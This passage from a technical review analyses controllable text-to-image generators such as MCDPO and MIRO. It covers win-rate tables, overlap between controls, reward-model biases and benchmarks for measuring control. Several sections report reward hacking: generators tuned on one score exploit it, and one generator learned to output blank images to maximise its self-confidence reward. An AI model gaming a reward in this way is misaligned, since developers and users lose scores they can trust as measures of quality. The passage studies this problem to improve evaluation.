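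Jang and colleagues published the numbers for such a table. They used the Stable Diffusion 1.5 version of MCDPO, which takes an outcome vector as input, and changed one axis at a time from "lose" to "win". The entries are win rates against the untuned generator on Pick-a-Pic prompts. The training labels did not include ImageReward or MPS.

| Control turned on | PickScore | Aesthetic | HPSv2 | CLIP | ImageReward | MPS |
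|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human choice | 78.6 | 79.0 | 83.2 | 55.2 | 73.8 | 74.0 |
| PickScore | 78.1 | 79.0 | 85.1 | 57.6 | 78.4 | 69.9 |
| Aesthetic | 77.3 | 95.8 | 79.1 | 49.3 | 73.1 | 68.8 |
| HPSv2 | 77.0 | 79.5 | 85.6 | 59.0 | 77.8 | 71.1 |
| CLIP | 76.4 | 76.5 | 85.1 | 59.0 | 75.0 | 67.8 |
| All five | 86.2 | 91.9 | 93.4 | 57.6 | 82.9 | 76.8 |

The paper has no row with every control set to "tie", so it is unclear how much of each win rate comes from the control. Tuning probably improved the images regardless of what the user requests. Even the CLIP control wins 76.5 per cent of comparisons on appeal. Comparing rows within one column avoids this problem, because the missing baseline would be the same for all rows.

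Only the aesthetic control has a clear advantage on the quality it targets. It gives an aesthetic win rate of 95.8, while the other four controls give 76.5 to 79.5. The HPSv2 win rate is 85.6 under its own control and 85.1 under both the CLIP and PickScore controls. The CLIP win rate is 59.0 under both its own control and the HPSv2 control. The PickScore win rate is slightly higher under the human-choice control (78.6) than under its own (78.1).

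These gaps are too small to mean much. The detailed win rates for these prompts are nearly all multiples of 0.04 per cent, which suggests that each rate comes from 2,500 comparisons. Half a percentage point would then be about a dozen images, and the standard error of each rate would be 0.7 to 1 percentage point. The human-choice control has no column of its own, but it gives the highest win rate on MPS, which estimates human preference.

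Jang and colleagues nevertheless conclude that MCDPO has learned an "independently controllable representation per dimension". For CLIP, they cite a rise in win rate from 57.6 with all five controls on to 59.0 with only the CLIP control on. But the HPSv2 control alone produces the same CLIP win rate. Both settings leave out the aesthetic control, which lowers CLIP, so the rise may come from turning that control off.

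### Why three of the controls overlap

The training labels for PickScore, HPSv2 and CLIP are positively correlated. Jang and colleagues report correlations of 0.47 between PickScore and HPSv2, 0.43 between HPSv2 and CLIP, and 0.42 between PickScore and CLIP. The aesthetic label is nearly uncorrelated with the others (−0.07 to 0.11). Human choice correlates at 0.26 with PickScore and at most 0.13 with the rest.

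Correlated labels produce overlapping controls because a "tie" label gives the network little information about an axis, so it does not hold that axis fixed. The PickScore control contrasts images that win on PickScore with images that lose. The winners usually do better on HPSv2 and CLIP as well, so guidance raises all three scores. MIRO's single-axis control does hold the other scores fixed, so it should overlap less, but the only evidence for this is sample images.

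Correlation explains only part of the overlap. If the score differences follow a normal distribution, an image that leads by one standard deviation on PickScore leads by an average of 0.47 standard deviations on HPSv2. The HPSv2 control should therefore raise HPSv2 about twice as much as the PickScore control does. Their win rates, 85.6 and 85.1, differ by only half a point, so this can be true only if the HPSv2 control adds about one point.

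The labels also differ often enough for the network to learn to tell them apart. PickScore and HPSv2 have a correlation of 0.47, which means they score different images higher in roughly a quarter to a third of pairs. Dufour and colleagues' formula for the effective number of independent axes gives 3.9 for these five labels, but MCDPO's controls behave more like two, one for appeal and one for everything else. A likely reason is that the network's implicit reward predicts the labels only weakly, and HPSv2's labels most weakly.

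The overlap does not seem to come from putting five axes into one network, because the specialists that Jang and colleagues trained on one label each overlap too. Among those trained with the conditional method, the HPSv2 win rate was 88.5 for the PickScore specialist, 88.0 for the HPSv2 specialist and 87.2 for the aesthetics specialist. With ordinary DPO, the PickScore specialist beat the HPSv2 specialist on HPSv2 (72.0 to 70.1) and the CLIP specialist on CLIP (59.2 to 58.5).

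### What the aesthetic control costs

The aesthetic control has the clearest effect on its own axis but also the largest side effects. It lowers the CLIP win rate to 49.3, so the images match their prompts no better than the untuned generator's. The other controls give CLIP win rates of 55.2 to 59.0. HPSv2 is also lowest under the aesthetic control, at 79.1.

The label correlations do not explain these losses. If score differences are normally distributed, raising the aesthetic win rate from about 78% to 96% with a correlation of −0.07 would lower the CLIP win rate by roughly two or three points, but the actual difference was about eight. The aesthetic and HPSv2 labels have a slightly positive correlation, so HPSv2 should have risen a little. This may be because the correlations describe ordinary training pairs, while guidance pushes images much further, to a point where the generator can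 make them more appealing only by following the prompt less closely.

### Adding one control after another

Jang and colleagues also turned the controls on cumulatively, starting with human choice.

| Controls turned on | PickScore | Aesthetic | HPSv2 | CLIP | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human choice | 78.6 | 79.0 | 83.2 | 55.2 | 74.0 |
| + PickScore | 83.1 | 81.5 | 88.4 | 57.2 | 76.5 |
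| + Aesthetic | 86.0 | 94.8 | 88.6 | 49.1 | 79.1 |
| + HPSv2 | 89.9 | 94.7 | 91.3 | 52.0 | 81.2 |
| + CLIP | 86.2 | 91.9 | 93.4 | 57.6 | 81.5 |

Adding each control raises its own score, which the researchers take as evidence that the axes contribute independently. But the side effects are sometimes larger than the intended effects. Adding the PickScore control raised PickScore by 4.5 points and HPSv2 by 5.2. Adding the HPSv2 control raised HPSv2 by 2.7 points and PickScore by 3.9. Adding the CLIP control raised CLIP by 5.6 points but lowered PickScore by 3.7 and the aesthetic win rate by 2.8.

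The average rose with each added control, even when CLIP fell by 8.1 points. Some of that rise may come from a stronger overall push, since each added control makes the "win" and "lose" inputs differ in one more entry. The controls were added in only one order, with CLIP last. By then the aesthetic control had already reduced prompt match, so the CLIP control had more to recover than it would have had earlier.

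### Turning appeal on late

The schedule that leaves aesthetics at "tie" for the first 25 of 50 steps recovers some prompt match with little loss of appeal, as the CLIP and aesthetic win rates showed. It also raised PickScore from 86.2 to 88.0 and MPS from 76.8 to 78.4, but lowered HPSv2 from 93.4 to 91.2 and ImageReward from 82.9 to 81.0. The average stayed at 81.5. The change in timing therefore shifted the balance between the axes but did not make the aesthetic control more specific.

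Most of the gain in aesthetic score seems to come from the later steps. With only the human-choice and PickScore controls on, the aesthetic win rate was 81.5. It was 90.6 with the aesthetic control turned on halfway through sampling and 91.9 with it on throughout, although both of those runs also had the HPSv2 and CLIP controls on. The LAION predictor may respond strongly to colour, light and texture, which a sampler can still change after the layout has formed.

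Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues (2024), in *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, give further support for late steering. They found that early steps determine which broad kind of image emerges and that later steps add fine detail. Their method, Annealed Importance Guidance, blends a base model with one tuned on a reward:

prediction = γ(t) × base + (1 − γ(t)) × tuned

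The weight γ falls from 1 at the start of generation to 0 at the end, so the base model determines the composition and the tuned model completes the image. This is equivalent to raising the strength control for a single tuned model from 0 to 1 during sampling.

Jena and colleagues tested it on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and Stable Diffusion XL, tuned on PickScore or HPSv2. In a study with 36 participants and more than 1,500 votes, people preferred the blended images to the tuned model's for variety and quality, and the blended images matched the prompts at least as well. The study used one reward at a time, so it supports steering late but does not test whether doing so separates one quality axis from another.

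### Asking MIRO for less appeal

MIRO allows a finer test because users can request intermediate aesthetic levels. Using the version trained on a mixture of web and synthetic captions, Dufour and colleagues raised the requested aesthetic level from low to high and kept the other six controls at their maximum. The aesthetic score rose steadily from 3.7 to 6.3, so the control had the intended effect across its range.

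Prompt match followed a different pattern, peaking before the aesthetic level reached its maximum. The GenEval score peaked at 74.9 with the aesthetic level at 0.625 and fell to 67.7 at the maximum of 1.0. The CLIP score from OpenAI's original model, which was not used to label the training data, peaked earlier, at an aesthetic level of 0.375.

| Measure | Appeal at 0.625 | Appeal at 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
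| Aesthetic score | 5.24 | 6.28 |
| ImageReward | 1.18 | 1.11 |
| Two objects (%) | 79 | 73 |
| Position (%) | 58 | 46 |
| Counting (%) | 71 | 61 |
| Colours (%) | 85 | 77 |
| Colour on the right object (%) | 58 | 52 |

Every GenEval sub-test score was higher at an aesthetic level of 0.625 than at the maximum, so the maximum is a poor default for anyone who wants the image to match the prompt. The levels are ranks, so 0.625 corresponds to a picture somewhat above the middle of the training collection in aesthetic appeal. HPSv2 and PickScore rose with the aesthetic level, but their rounded values were the same at these two settings.

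Lowering the setting makes the target image less attractive, but it also narrows the contrast with the unwanted side, where appeal stays at the lowest level. The experiment cannot separate the effect of changing the target from the effect of a weaker push towards it. The researchers also chose 0.625 because of its GenEval score, so that score may be slightly inflated.

Dufour and colleagues trained seven more versions of MIRO, each without one of the rewards and with web captions only. Leaving out the aesthetic score produced a similar gain.

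| Reward left out | Aesthetic | ImageReward | PickScore | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.28 | 1.06 | 0.220 | 57 |
| Aesthetic | 5.05 | 1.03 | 0.217 | 63 |
| PickScore | 6.31 | 0.98 | 0.217 | 53 |
| ImageReward | 6.23 | 0.92 | 0.220 | 51 |
| HPSv2 | 6.20 | 0.97 | 0.219 | 57 |
| CLIP | 6.37 | 0.94 | 0.219 | 53 |
| SciScore | 6.34 | 1.01 | 0.220 | 55 |
| VQAScore | 6.25 | 0.99 | 0.219 | 52 |

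The aesthetic score was the only reward whose removal raised the GenEval score. All six sub-tests improved, with the largest gain on colours, from 69 to 83 per cent. A developer could get much the same benefit by keeping the aesthetic label and lowering its setting, and users could still raise it when they want more appealing images.

The table also shows overlap between the rewards. Removing the CLIP label lowered the ImageReward score almost as much as removing the ImageReward label. Removing the aesthetic label lowered the PickScore score by the same amount as removing the PickScore label, even though the two labels are almost uncorrelated in MCDPO's training data. Side effects measured on one generator may therefore not apply to another trained on different images.

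### Side effects when a reward is trained in

Similar trade-offs appear in models without adjustable controls. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, tuned the image generator Janus-Pro on one reward at a time and tracked other scores during training. Training on HPSv2 raised HPSv2 and the aesthetic score but lowered scores for whether the right objects were present. Training on an object detector's score did the reverse, producing simpler images that centred on the requested objects but scored lower on appeal and human preference. PickScore and VQAScore showed no consistent trend under any of the rewards.

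Combining HPSv2 with the detector gave steadier, more moderate gains on both. The images were still oversaturated, like those from the model trained on HPSv2 alone, which suggests that adding a second reward does not necessarily remove the side effects of the first.

These conclusions depend strongly on the choice of measure. Hong and colleagues also tested the finished models on WISE, a benchmark that scores prompt consistency, realism and aesthetic quality separately.

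| Training reward | Consistency | Realism | Aesthetic quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| HPSv2 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| Object detector | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| HPSv2 and detector | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.60 |

On this benchmark, training on each reward improved all three qualities, and training on HPSv2 improved prompt consistency as much as training on the detector did. A response table based only on the detector would have shown prompt match getting worse, while WISE shows it improving.

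### Rare combinations of settings

A control can also fail because the training data contains few examples of the requested combination of scores. Dufour and colleagues' proof about diversity assumes that every combination of scores occurs for every caption. Real data cannot satisfy this assumption, because a web caption usually belongs to one image and so has only one score vector.

MCDPO's single-axis controls have this problem too. Reward dropout hid each automatic label in at most a fifth of pairs, so if it treated the labels independently, any three particular labels were hidden together in less than 1 per cent of pairs. It never hid the human label, so that label was "tie" in training only when a person had called the two images equal. Turning on one automatic axis alone therefore gives the network a combination of labels that was rare in training, which may be another reason the controls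 overlap.

Unusual requests do not always fail, as the MCDPO version trained only on conflicting pairs showed when asked to win on every axis.

### Requests beyond the data

Pushing a control too far can damage the image and make all the results look alike. Jena and colleagues show six pictures of an astronaut riding a rainbow unicorn, made by Stable Diffusion XL tuned on PickScore. The pictures score highly, but their poses and backgrounds have lost the variety of the base model's pictures. The researchers also prove that maximising the average reward, with no penalty for moving away from the base model, can be solved by a generator that always produces the single highest-scoring image for a prompt. A perfect reward model would not prevent this loss of variety.

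Yuan and colleagues studied what happens when the request itself exceeds the scores in the training data. In their theory, each data point is a list of D numbers that really varies in only d directions, and the reward is a simple linear function within those directions. They bound the gap between the requested reward a and the average reward obtained by the sum of three errors:

- the error in the reward model that labelled the data
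- the generator's error within the d directions found in the data
- the loss from producing samples outside those directions

The bound on the generator's error grows in proportion to a while a is below d. Above d, the training data cover the requested region poorly, and the bound grows with the square of a. This part of the bound shrinks only with the sixth root of the number of unlabelled examples, so halving it would take 64 times as many.

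Simulations with d = 16 and D = 64 followed the same pattern. At first, the average reward rose almost in line with the requested reward. Beyond a certain point it fell, as the samples moved away from the training data and out of the directions in which real data vary. Rewards also varied more from sample to sample when the requested reward was high.

The image experiment used Stable Diffusion 1.5 and an artificial reward that happened to favour colourful natural scenes. Because the researchers had defined the true reward, they could compare it with the predictions of a second network trained to estimate it. They requested targets from 1 to 16 and made 100 images for each combination of target and guidance strength. Higher targets raised the predicted reward but also widened the gap between the predicted and true rewards. In sample pictures of a cat with a glass of water and an astronaut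 on horseback, raising the target first made the colours more vivid and then degraded the images.

This experiment steered with the gradient of the estimating network, not with a score given to the generator as an input, so it is only indirect evidence about MIRO. In its formula, the target also acts as a strength setting. If m(z) is the predicted reward of a noisy image z and y is the target, the push is

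[(y − m(z)) / σ²] × gradient of m(z)

where 1/σ² is the guidance strength. For an image with a predicted reward of 1, raising the target from 2 to 16 makes the push fifteen times as strong. The damage at high targets may thus come from excessive guidance as much as from the request for an impossible score.

MIRO's users face a similar risk even though its scores stop at the top group. The guidance scale can still push an image past the best examples in the data, as it did in the earlier one-dimensional case.

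## What can automatic scores show when similar scores labelled the training data?

A generator that has learned PickScore's labels should get a high PickScore. A high score shows that training worked, but it is weak evidence that people would like the images better, because any error in PickScore affects both the labels and the test.

Much of the evidence for adjustable generators comes from scoring models that also labelled the training data. PickScore, HPSv2, CLIP and the aesthetic predictor labelled MCDPO's training pairs and supply four of its six test scores. Only the other two, ImageReward and MPS, are outside checks. All four reward models in MIRO's PartiPrompts results also labelled its training images. Its outside checks are GenEval and the score from OpenAI's original CLIP.

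### Which gains hold up on outside measures

MCDPO's lead over other methods is smaller on outside scores, but most of it remains. The table shows its lead on Stable Diffusion 1.5 over DSPO, another way of tuning on Pick-a-Pic's human choices. The leads are in percentage points of win rate, calculated from Jang and colleagues' published results for three prompt collections.

| Test score | Labelled MCDPO's data? | Pick-a-Pic | PartiPrompts | HPDv2 |
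|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | Yes | 9.8 | 12.9 | 9.7 |
| Aesthetic | Yes | 16.0 | 17.3 | 15.9 |
| HPSv2 | Yes | 11.5 | 7.0 | 6.5 |
| CLIP | Yes | −1.5 | −6.0 | −3.7 |
| ImageReward | No | 5.6 | 3.5 | 3.7 |
| MPS | No | 8.0 | 7.0 | 6.5 |

The largest lead is on the aesthetic score, which predicts users' choices least well. Ba, Zhang and colleagues tested how often reward models pick the same image as Pick-a-Pic's users in *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation*. PickScore agreed with the users on 74.8 per cent of pairs and the aesthetic predictor on 50.9 per cent, about the same as guessing. Users could therefore have no preference for a method's images even when its aesthetic win rate is above 90 per cent.

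The outside scores are less favourable to MCDPO on Stable Diffusion XL. It still had the highest MPS win rate on all three collections, but DSPO beat it on ImageReward for PartiPrompts, by 78.5 to 73.5. MCDPO's lead over ordinary DPO trained on conflict-free pairs is also only 3.7 points on ImageReward and 0.1 on MPS. In a small study with 100 prompts, people ranked MCDPO first more often than any of the four other systems.

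MIRO's clearest gain on a score not used to label its training data is on GenEval, though GenEval is not completely separate from the labels. GenEval uses CLIP as well as an object detector, and a different version of CLIP produced one of MIRO's labels.

### How a generator inherits a reward model's faults

A reward model can pass on its faults through the labels alone, and a simple case shows by how much.

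Suppose that a reward model's score is R = q + 0.5s, where q is the quality people care about and s is colour saturation. Let q and s be independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The label records only R, so the generator cannot tell how much of a high score came from quality. Among images with score R, the averages are

mean quality = R / 1.25 and mean saturation = 0.5R / 1.25

A score two standard deviations above the mean is R = 2.24. Images with that score average 1.79 in quality and 0.89 in saturation. A user who requests that score gets better pictures that are also much more saturated than usual, and guidance increases both further.

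A held-out reward model with the same bias would give these images an average score of 2.24 and appear to confirm the whole improvement, while an unbiased judge would give them 1.79. Testing with a different reward model therefore helps only to the extent that its errors differ from those in the labels.

For example, *Improving Text-to-Image Generation with Intrinsic Self-Confidence Rewards* (Kim and Cho, CVPR 2026) reports results for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium before and after reinforcement learning on PickScore alone.

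| Measure | Before tuning | After tuning on PickScore |
|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 22.34 | 23.50 |
| HPSv2.1 | 0.279 | 0.314 |
| ImageReward | 0.84 | 1.26 |
| Aesthetic score | 5.36 | 5.90 |
| GenEval (%) | 65 | 54 |

The three outside measures here, HPSv2.1 (a later version of HPSv2), ImageReward and the aesthetic score, all rose. Someone who checked only those would have missed the 11-point fall on GenEval. People might still prefer the tuned model's images, but three more automatic scores can't show whether they do.

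### Random errors and systematic errors

Jang and colleagues acknowledge that the accuracy of the labelling models limits MCDPO. They tested the effect of bad labels by randomly flipping entries of the outcome vector. MCDPO's average win rate was 81.5 with the original labels, 80.6 with 10 per cent of the labels flipped on each axis, and 80.7 with 20 per cent flipped.

This robustness makes sense because random errors largely cancel out. If 20 of every 100 labels are wrong, they offset 20 of the 80 correct ones, which leaves the net signal in the same direction at 60 per cent of its full strength.

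When a reward model scores saturated colours too highly, the resulting label errors all favour those colours, so adding more data teaches the bias more reliably. The test did not introduce errors of this kind. It also could not have detected those already in the labels, since four of the six scores in the average came from the reward models that produced the labels. How much bad labels harm MCDPO therefore depends less on how often a reward model is wrong than on whether its errors follow a pattern that the generator can learn.

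### Training on one reward and on seven

The MIRO experiments include an extreme case of a generator that exploits one score. Dufour and colleagues trained seven versions of their generator on web captions, giving each version a single reward as an input.

| Reward given as an input | Aesthetic | ImageReward | HPSv2 | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 5.18 | 0.52 | 0.25 | 52 |
| Aesthetic | 6.65 | 0.00 | 0.26 | 33 |
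| ImageReward | 5.31 | 1.04 | 0.27 | 57 |
| HPSv2 | 5.47 | 0.90 | 0.29 | 56 |
| PickScore | 5.16 | 0.76 | 0.26 | 57 |
| CLIP | 5.04 | 0.73 | 0.25 | 57 |
| VQAScore | 4.88 | 0.64 | 0.25 | 57 |
| SciScore | 4.62 | 0.56 | 0.24 | 58 |
| All seven (MIRO) | 6.28 | 1.06 | 0.29 | 57 |

The aesthetic-only model had the highest appeal score and by far the lowest GenEval score. It failed about a quarter of the prompts that ask for a single object, whereas the baseline failed 6 per cent. HPSv2 rose slightly, from 0.25 to 0.26, so HPSv2 alone would not have revealed these failures.

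Part of the collapse may come from the sampler. MIRO's guidance contrasts two predictions that both use the caption. In the aesthetic-only model, these predictions differ only in appeal, so the guidance does not strengthen the prompt's influence. The other six rewards all reflect the prompt to some degree. Sampling the aesthetic-only model with ordinary prompt guidance as well would help show how much damage the aesthetic label itself does, but Dufour and colleagues do not report such a test.

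The MIRO paper concludes that several rewards prevent this kind of exploitation because the generator has to balance them. MIRO does combine high appeal with a GenEval score of 57, unlike the aesthetic-only model. However, six of the seven single-reward models scored between 56 and 58 on GenEval, so adding more rewards did not improve prompt match in this comparison. The combination adds a high result on every preference score at once, and all of those scores were used to label the training data.

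MIRO's GenEval score rose when Dufour and colleagues left out the aesthetic reward or asked for less aesthetic appeal. The other six rewards evidently limited the damage from the aesthetic reward but did not prevent it.

The argument also depends on the rewards having different faults. An image that scores well on one reward because of a fault in it may score badly on another, but if the same irrelevant feature raises all the rewards, none of them will counteract it. Finding that several of the seven reward models give high scores to a feature people do not want would be evidence against the argument.

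### What reward models favour

Attractive faces are one such feature. In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) asked 47 people to rank sets of four faces. They described all the faces as AI-generated, but half were real photographs. Among the real photographs, participants tended to rank a face higher if they found it more attractive, even when they were asked to judge only image fidelity and quality. The effect was stronger when they were asked for their aesthetic preference.

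Reward models trained on human choices appear to have learned the same tendency. Mannering and colleagues took 100 photographs of faces, edited 40 attributes one at a time and measured how the scores changed. Scores from PickScore, MPS, HPSv2.1 and HPSv3 each correlated most strongly with the attribute "attractive". ImageReward showed a weaker effect, perhaps because the people who ranked its training images were told to consider prompt match, fidelity and harmlessness. The editing tool learned "attractive" from labelled photographs of celebrities, so those edits may also have changed related features, such as apparent age.

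MPS is a weaker outside check on MCDPO because it shares this bias with PickScore and probably with HPSv2. ImageReward is more independent in this respect but has its own biases. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) reports that every reward model it tested consistently favoured certain demographic groups when images differed mainly in race or gender presentation.

When its researchers used ReNO to optimise the starting noise for HPS or ImageReward, pictures of varied people converged on White subjects.

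Reward models can also undervalue detail. Ba, Zhang and colleagues explain this by treating the CLIP score as the information an image shares with its prompt, divided by the square root of the product of the prompt's information and the image's. If a prompt contains 2 units of information and an image contains 4, including the prompt's 2, the score is 2/√8, or 0.71. Adding 4 units of background detail lowers the score to 2/√16, or 0.5, although the image still shows everything in the prompt. MCDPO's nearly flat CLIP results may therefore partly reflect more detailed images, and do not prove that prompt match failed to improve.

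### Pictures that are meant to be unattractive

Some users want a blurred, harsh or gloomy picture. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, tested whether reward models score such pictures higher when the prompt asks for them. They took 300 ordinary captions and had a language model add features that people usually dislike, such as poor lighting or clashing colours. Image generators made one picture from each original caption and one from the altered version. Each reward model scored both pictures against the altered prompt. A large vision-language model, whose judgments agreed well with people's, determined which picture fitted that prompt better.

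The table sets these results beside the correlations that Mannering and colleagues found between "attractive" edits and scores.

| Model | Correlation with "attractive" edits | Picked the better-fitting picture (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Not among its five strongest | 91.3 |
| PickScore | 0.64 | 85.1 |
| ImageReward | 0.30 | 76.2 |
| MPS | 0.49 | 70.6 |
| HPSv2.1 | 0.68 | 56.5 |
| HPSv3 | 0.52 | 38.1 |

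CLIP, which was not trained on human preferences, did better than every preference model in the table, so the prompts were not too hard to understand. HPSv3 usually gave the higher score to the conventional picture that ignored the request. On a scale that normally runs from about 0 to 15, it also scored real photographs with deliberate blur, grain or unusual exposure an average of 5.9 points below clean generated versions that left out the requested style. PickScore did much better, so the problem varies greatly between reward models.

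Guo and colleagues also found the bias in a generator, DanceFlux, which is a version of FLUX-dev tuned on HPSv2.1 and CLIP. For about 64 per cent of the altered prompts, the picture DanceFlux made from the altered prompt fitted that prompt no better than the picture it made from the original caption. In a separate test of facial expressions, scored from 0 to 1, DanceFlux got 0.61 for happy faces and 0.27 for angry ones, while FLUX-dev got 0.50 and 0.51.

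A generator with score inputs may have an advantage here, because the user can request low appeal. But a low aesthetic level covers any picture that the predictor scores poorly, whether it is deliberately grainy or simply botched. High settings for PickScore and HPSv2 may also make the image's style more conventional. The MIRO and MCDPO experiments do not test such prompts.

### Does GenEval still agree with people?

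GenEval judges images with a fixed set of vision networks instead of a preference model, but its scores have become less accurate as image generators have changed. *GenEval* reported strong agreement with human judgment when it introduced the test in 2023. *GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) found that the original test had since drifted far from human judgment, with an absolute error of up to 17.7 per cent for current models.

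*EPIC* (2026), which introduces a method for improving prompt match during generation, used GPT-5.5 to re-examine images that GenEval had marked as failures. GPT-5.5 judged some of them correct in every category of the test, including counting and position. The audit covered only failures, so it does not show how often GenEval passes a wrong image. *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026), a technical report on a family of image generators, lists GenEval results for reference only, citing a substantial gap between them and human preference. This is a weaker objection, since an image can pass all of GenEval's checks and still be ugly.

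The drift matters less when MIRO is compared with its baseline than when it is compared with FLUX-dev. MIRO and its baseline have the same size and training images, so the judge probably makes similar mistakes on both, and the 11-point gain with mixed captions is hard to dismiss. MIRO's one-point lead over FLUX-dev is much less certain, because the two generators produce very different images and an error of several points in either result could reverse their order.

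### A reward from the generator itself

Kim and Cho tried to avoid outside scores in training altogether. Their method, SOLACE, rewards a generator for images that it can easily recover from noise. They reasoned that a generator trained on a huge number of real pictures and captions should be better at denoising an image that looks real and fits its prompt.

For each prompt, the generator makes 16 images. SOLACE adds the same eight samples of noise to each one, at several noise levels, and asks the generator to predict that noise. With the earlier notation, the network's velocity v estimates ε − x, so v + x is an estimate of the noise. The reward is

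average over noise levels of −log(mean of ‖v + x − ε‖²)

where the mean covers the eight noise samples. Halving the error raises the reward by 0.69. Reinforcement learning then makes the images with above-average rewards more likely. The method works on the compressed image code, so it needs neither a decoder nor a reward model to calculate the reward.

SOLACE doesn't use any of the usual test scores in training, so all of them are outside measures. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, GenEval rose from 65 to 71 per cent and the accuracy of text in images from 61 to 67 per cent. The training prompts came from the same collection as the text test, which may have contributed to the gain in text accuracy. Preference scores barely changed. PickScore went from 22.34 to 22.41, ImageReward from 0.84 to 0.87 and HPSv2.1 from 0.279 to 0.278. In a study with 40 participants and about 3,600 responses, people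 preferred the SOLACE images both for their realism or appeal and for how well they matched the prompt.

SOLACE can also reverse some of the harm done by tuning on an outside reward. It raised the GenEval score of the model tuned on PickScore from 54 to 77 per cent. The model's PickScore fell from 23.50 to 22.73, which removed about two thirds of the gain from the earlier tuning, though Kim and Cho describe the loss on the original reward as mild. Models tuned on GenEval or on text accuracy lost less, each falling three percentage points on its original reward.

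A generator can also exploit its own confidence. When Kim and Cho trained on too many of the generation steps, the model began producing blank or textureless images, because noise is easy to identify against a flat background. They prevented this by training on only the last 60 per cent of the steps and using ordinary prompt guidance to make the candidate images.

Self-confidence also gives each image a single score, with no separate values for appeal, safety or prompt match. Kim and Cho acknowledge that it cannot target a particular goal on its own, so a developer who wants adjustable axes still needs labels from another source.

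## What would benchmarks and human studies of control have to measure?

Benchmarks and human studies would have to measure image quality separately from control, which is how the images change when the user moves a setting. A generator can do well on one and badly on the other. Published results often mix the two, as in MCDPO's win rates against an untuned generator.

*ArtWhisperer* (2023), an early study of how people steer image generators with prompts, found no consensus on how to measure control. Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025), in *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, offer a formula that separates it from quality. Let r(x) be how well an image x meets a user's goal. The user's shortfall then has two parts:

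producibility gap = best r of any possible image − best r the generator can produce

steerability gap = best r the generator can produce − r of the image the user gets

Suppose a user would rate their ideal image 10, the best image the generator can make 9, and the image they end up with 5. The generator's limits account for one point of the shortfall, and poor steering accounts for the other four, which are the steerability gap. A generator that can make only one image has no steerability gap, because the user always gets the best image it can make, so a good result on control means little without a result on quality.

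### Response and usable range

Suppose a control has K positions, and q(1) to q(K) are the average scores on its own axis at those positions. The simplest measure of a monotonic response is the share of steps that do not lower the score:

monotonicity = number of steps with q(k+1) ≥ q(k), divided by K − 1

*FlowSlider* (2026), which introduces a slider for editing images, uses a stricter version in which a step counts only if the image gets no further from the target description and no closer to the original picture. *UniSlider* (Serrano-Lozano, Ceylan and colleagues, 2026) counts the steps that go backwards and ignores drops smaller than a set tolerance, which would usually be noise. *SliderEdit++* (2026) has vision-language models compare neighbouring images and pick the one with the stronger edit, because image-text similarity scores often miss small differences.

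*ParetoSlider* measures control with Spearman's rank correlation between the requested setting and the measured score, which is 1 when the score rises with every increase in the setting. A high correlation is weak evidence of control when there are few settings. In the paper's tests, rewriting the prompt with a language model scored 1.00, but that method had only three settings, and three scores in random order would give the same result one time in six.

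A monotonic control can still be hard to use. The same study trained a generator to move between photorealism and a sketch style, then tested it at 21 settings on 100 prompts. It also tested Diffusion Blend and weight averaging at the same settings. The table gives photorealism and sketch scores from evaluators not used as training rewards.

| Weight on sketch | ParetoSlider | Diffusion Blend | Averaged weights |
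|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.63 / 0.14 | 0.65 / 0.13 | 0.65 / 0.13 |
| 0.25 | 0.62 / 0.14 | 0.56 / 0.15 | 0.59 / 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 / 0.16 | 0.25 / 0.16 | 0.13 / 0.19 |
| 0.75 | 0.20 / 0.19 | 0.10 / 0.17 | 0.09 / 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.16 / 0.20 | 0.07 / 0.19 | 0.07 / 0.19 |

The rank correlation between sketch weight and photorealism is −1.00 for all three methods, which is the right direction, since more weight on sketch should lower photorealism. But about nine tenths of ParetoSlider's change in photorealism happens in the middle half of its slider, and almost none in the first quarter. With averaged weights, photorealism drops from 0.59 to 0.13 in one quarter of the range.

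Two numbers describe this. The range is the highest average score minus the lowest, which for photorealism is 0.48 with ParetoSlider and 0.58 with the other two methods. The unevenness is the coefficient of variation of the steps:

unevenness = standard deviation of the step sizes / mean step size

Four equal steps of 0.25 have an unevenness of 0. Steps of 0, 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 cover the same total distance but have an unevenness of 1.28, and a user would find most of that slider useless.

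When a control setting specifies a requested level, as in MIRO, a test can also measure how closely the output matches that level. *AttriCtrl* (2025) controls the intensity of attributes such as brightness, detail, realism and safety, and measures error as the average absolute difference between the requested and measured intensities.

Prompt match needs different treatment because an image of, say, three requested cats either has all three or doesn't. Turning up a prompt-match control may raise the share of correct images without changing any single image gradually, so its effect can only be measured over many seeds (the numbers that fix the starting noise).

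### Side effects

A response table contains the raw material for measuring selectivity. Let e(i, j) be the change on axis i when control j goes from its lowest setting to its highest, divided by the standard deviation of axis i across ordinary images. Then

selectivity of control j = |e(j, j)| / sum of |e(i, j)| over all axes i

If an appeal control raises appeal by 0.8 standard deviations, lowers prompt match by 0.2 and changes nothing else, its selectivity is 0.8, compared with 1 for a perfect control.

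Random error lowers measured selectivity because the absolute values of the errors add up instead of canceling. If a control changes its target axis by 0.8 and has no effect on four other axes, a standard error of 0.1 on each of those four would lower its measured selectivity to about 0.7. A benchmark should therefore publish the signed changes and their errors along with the ratio. The axes must also be distinct. If PickScore and HPSv2 count as separate axes, a control that improves general preference looks unselective because the two networks measure much the same thing.

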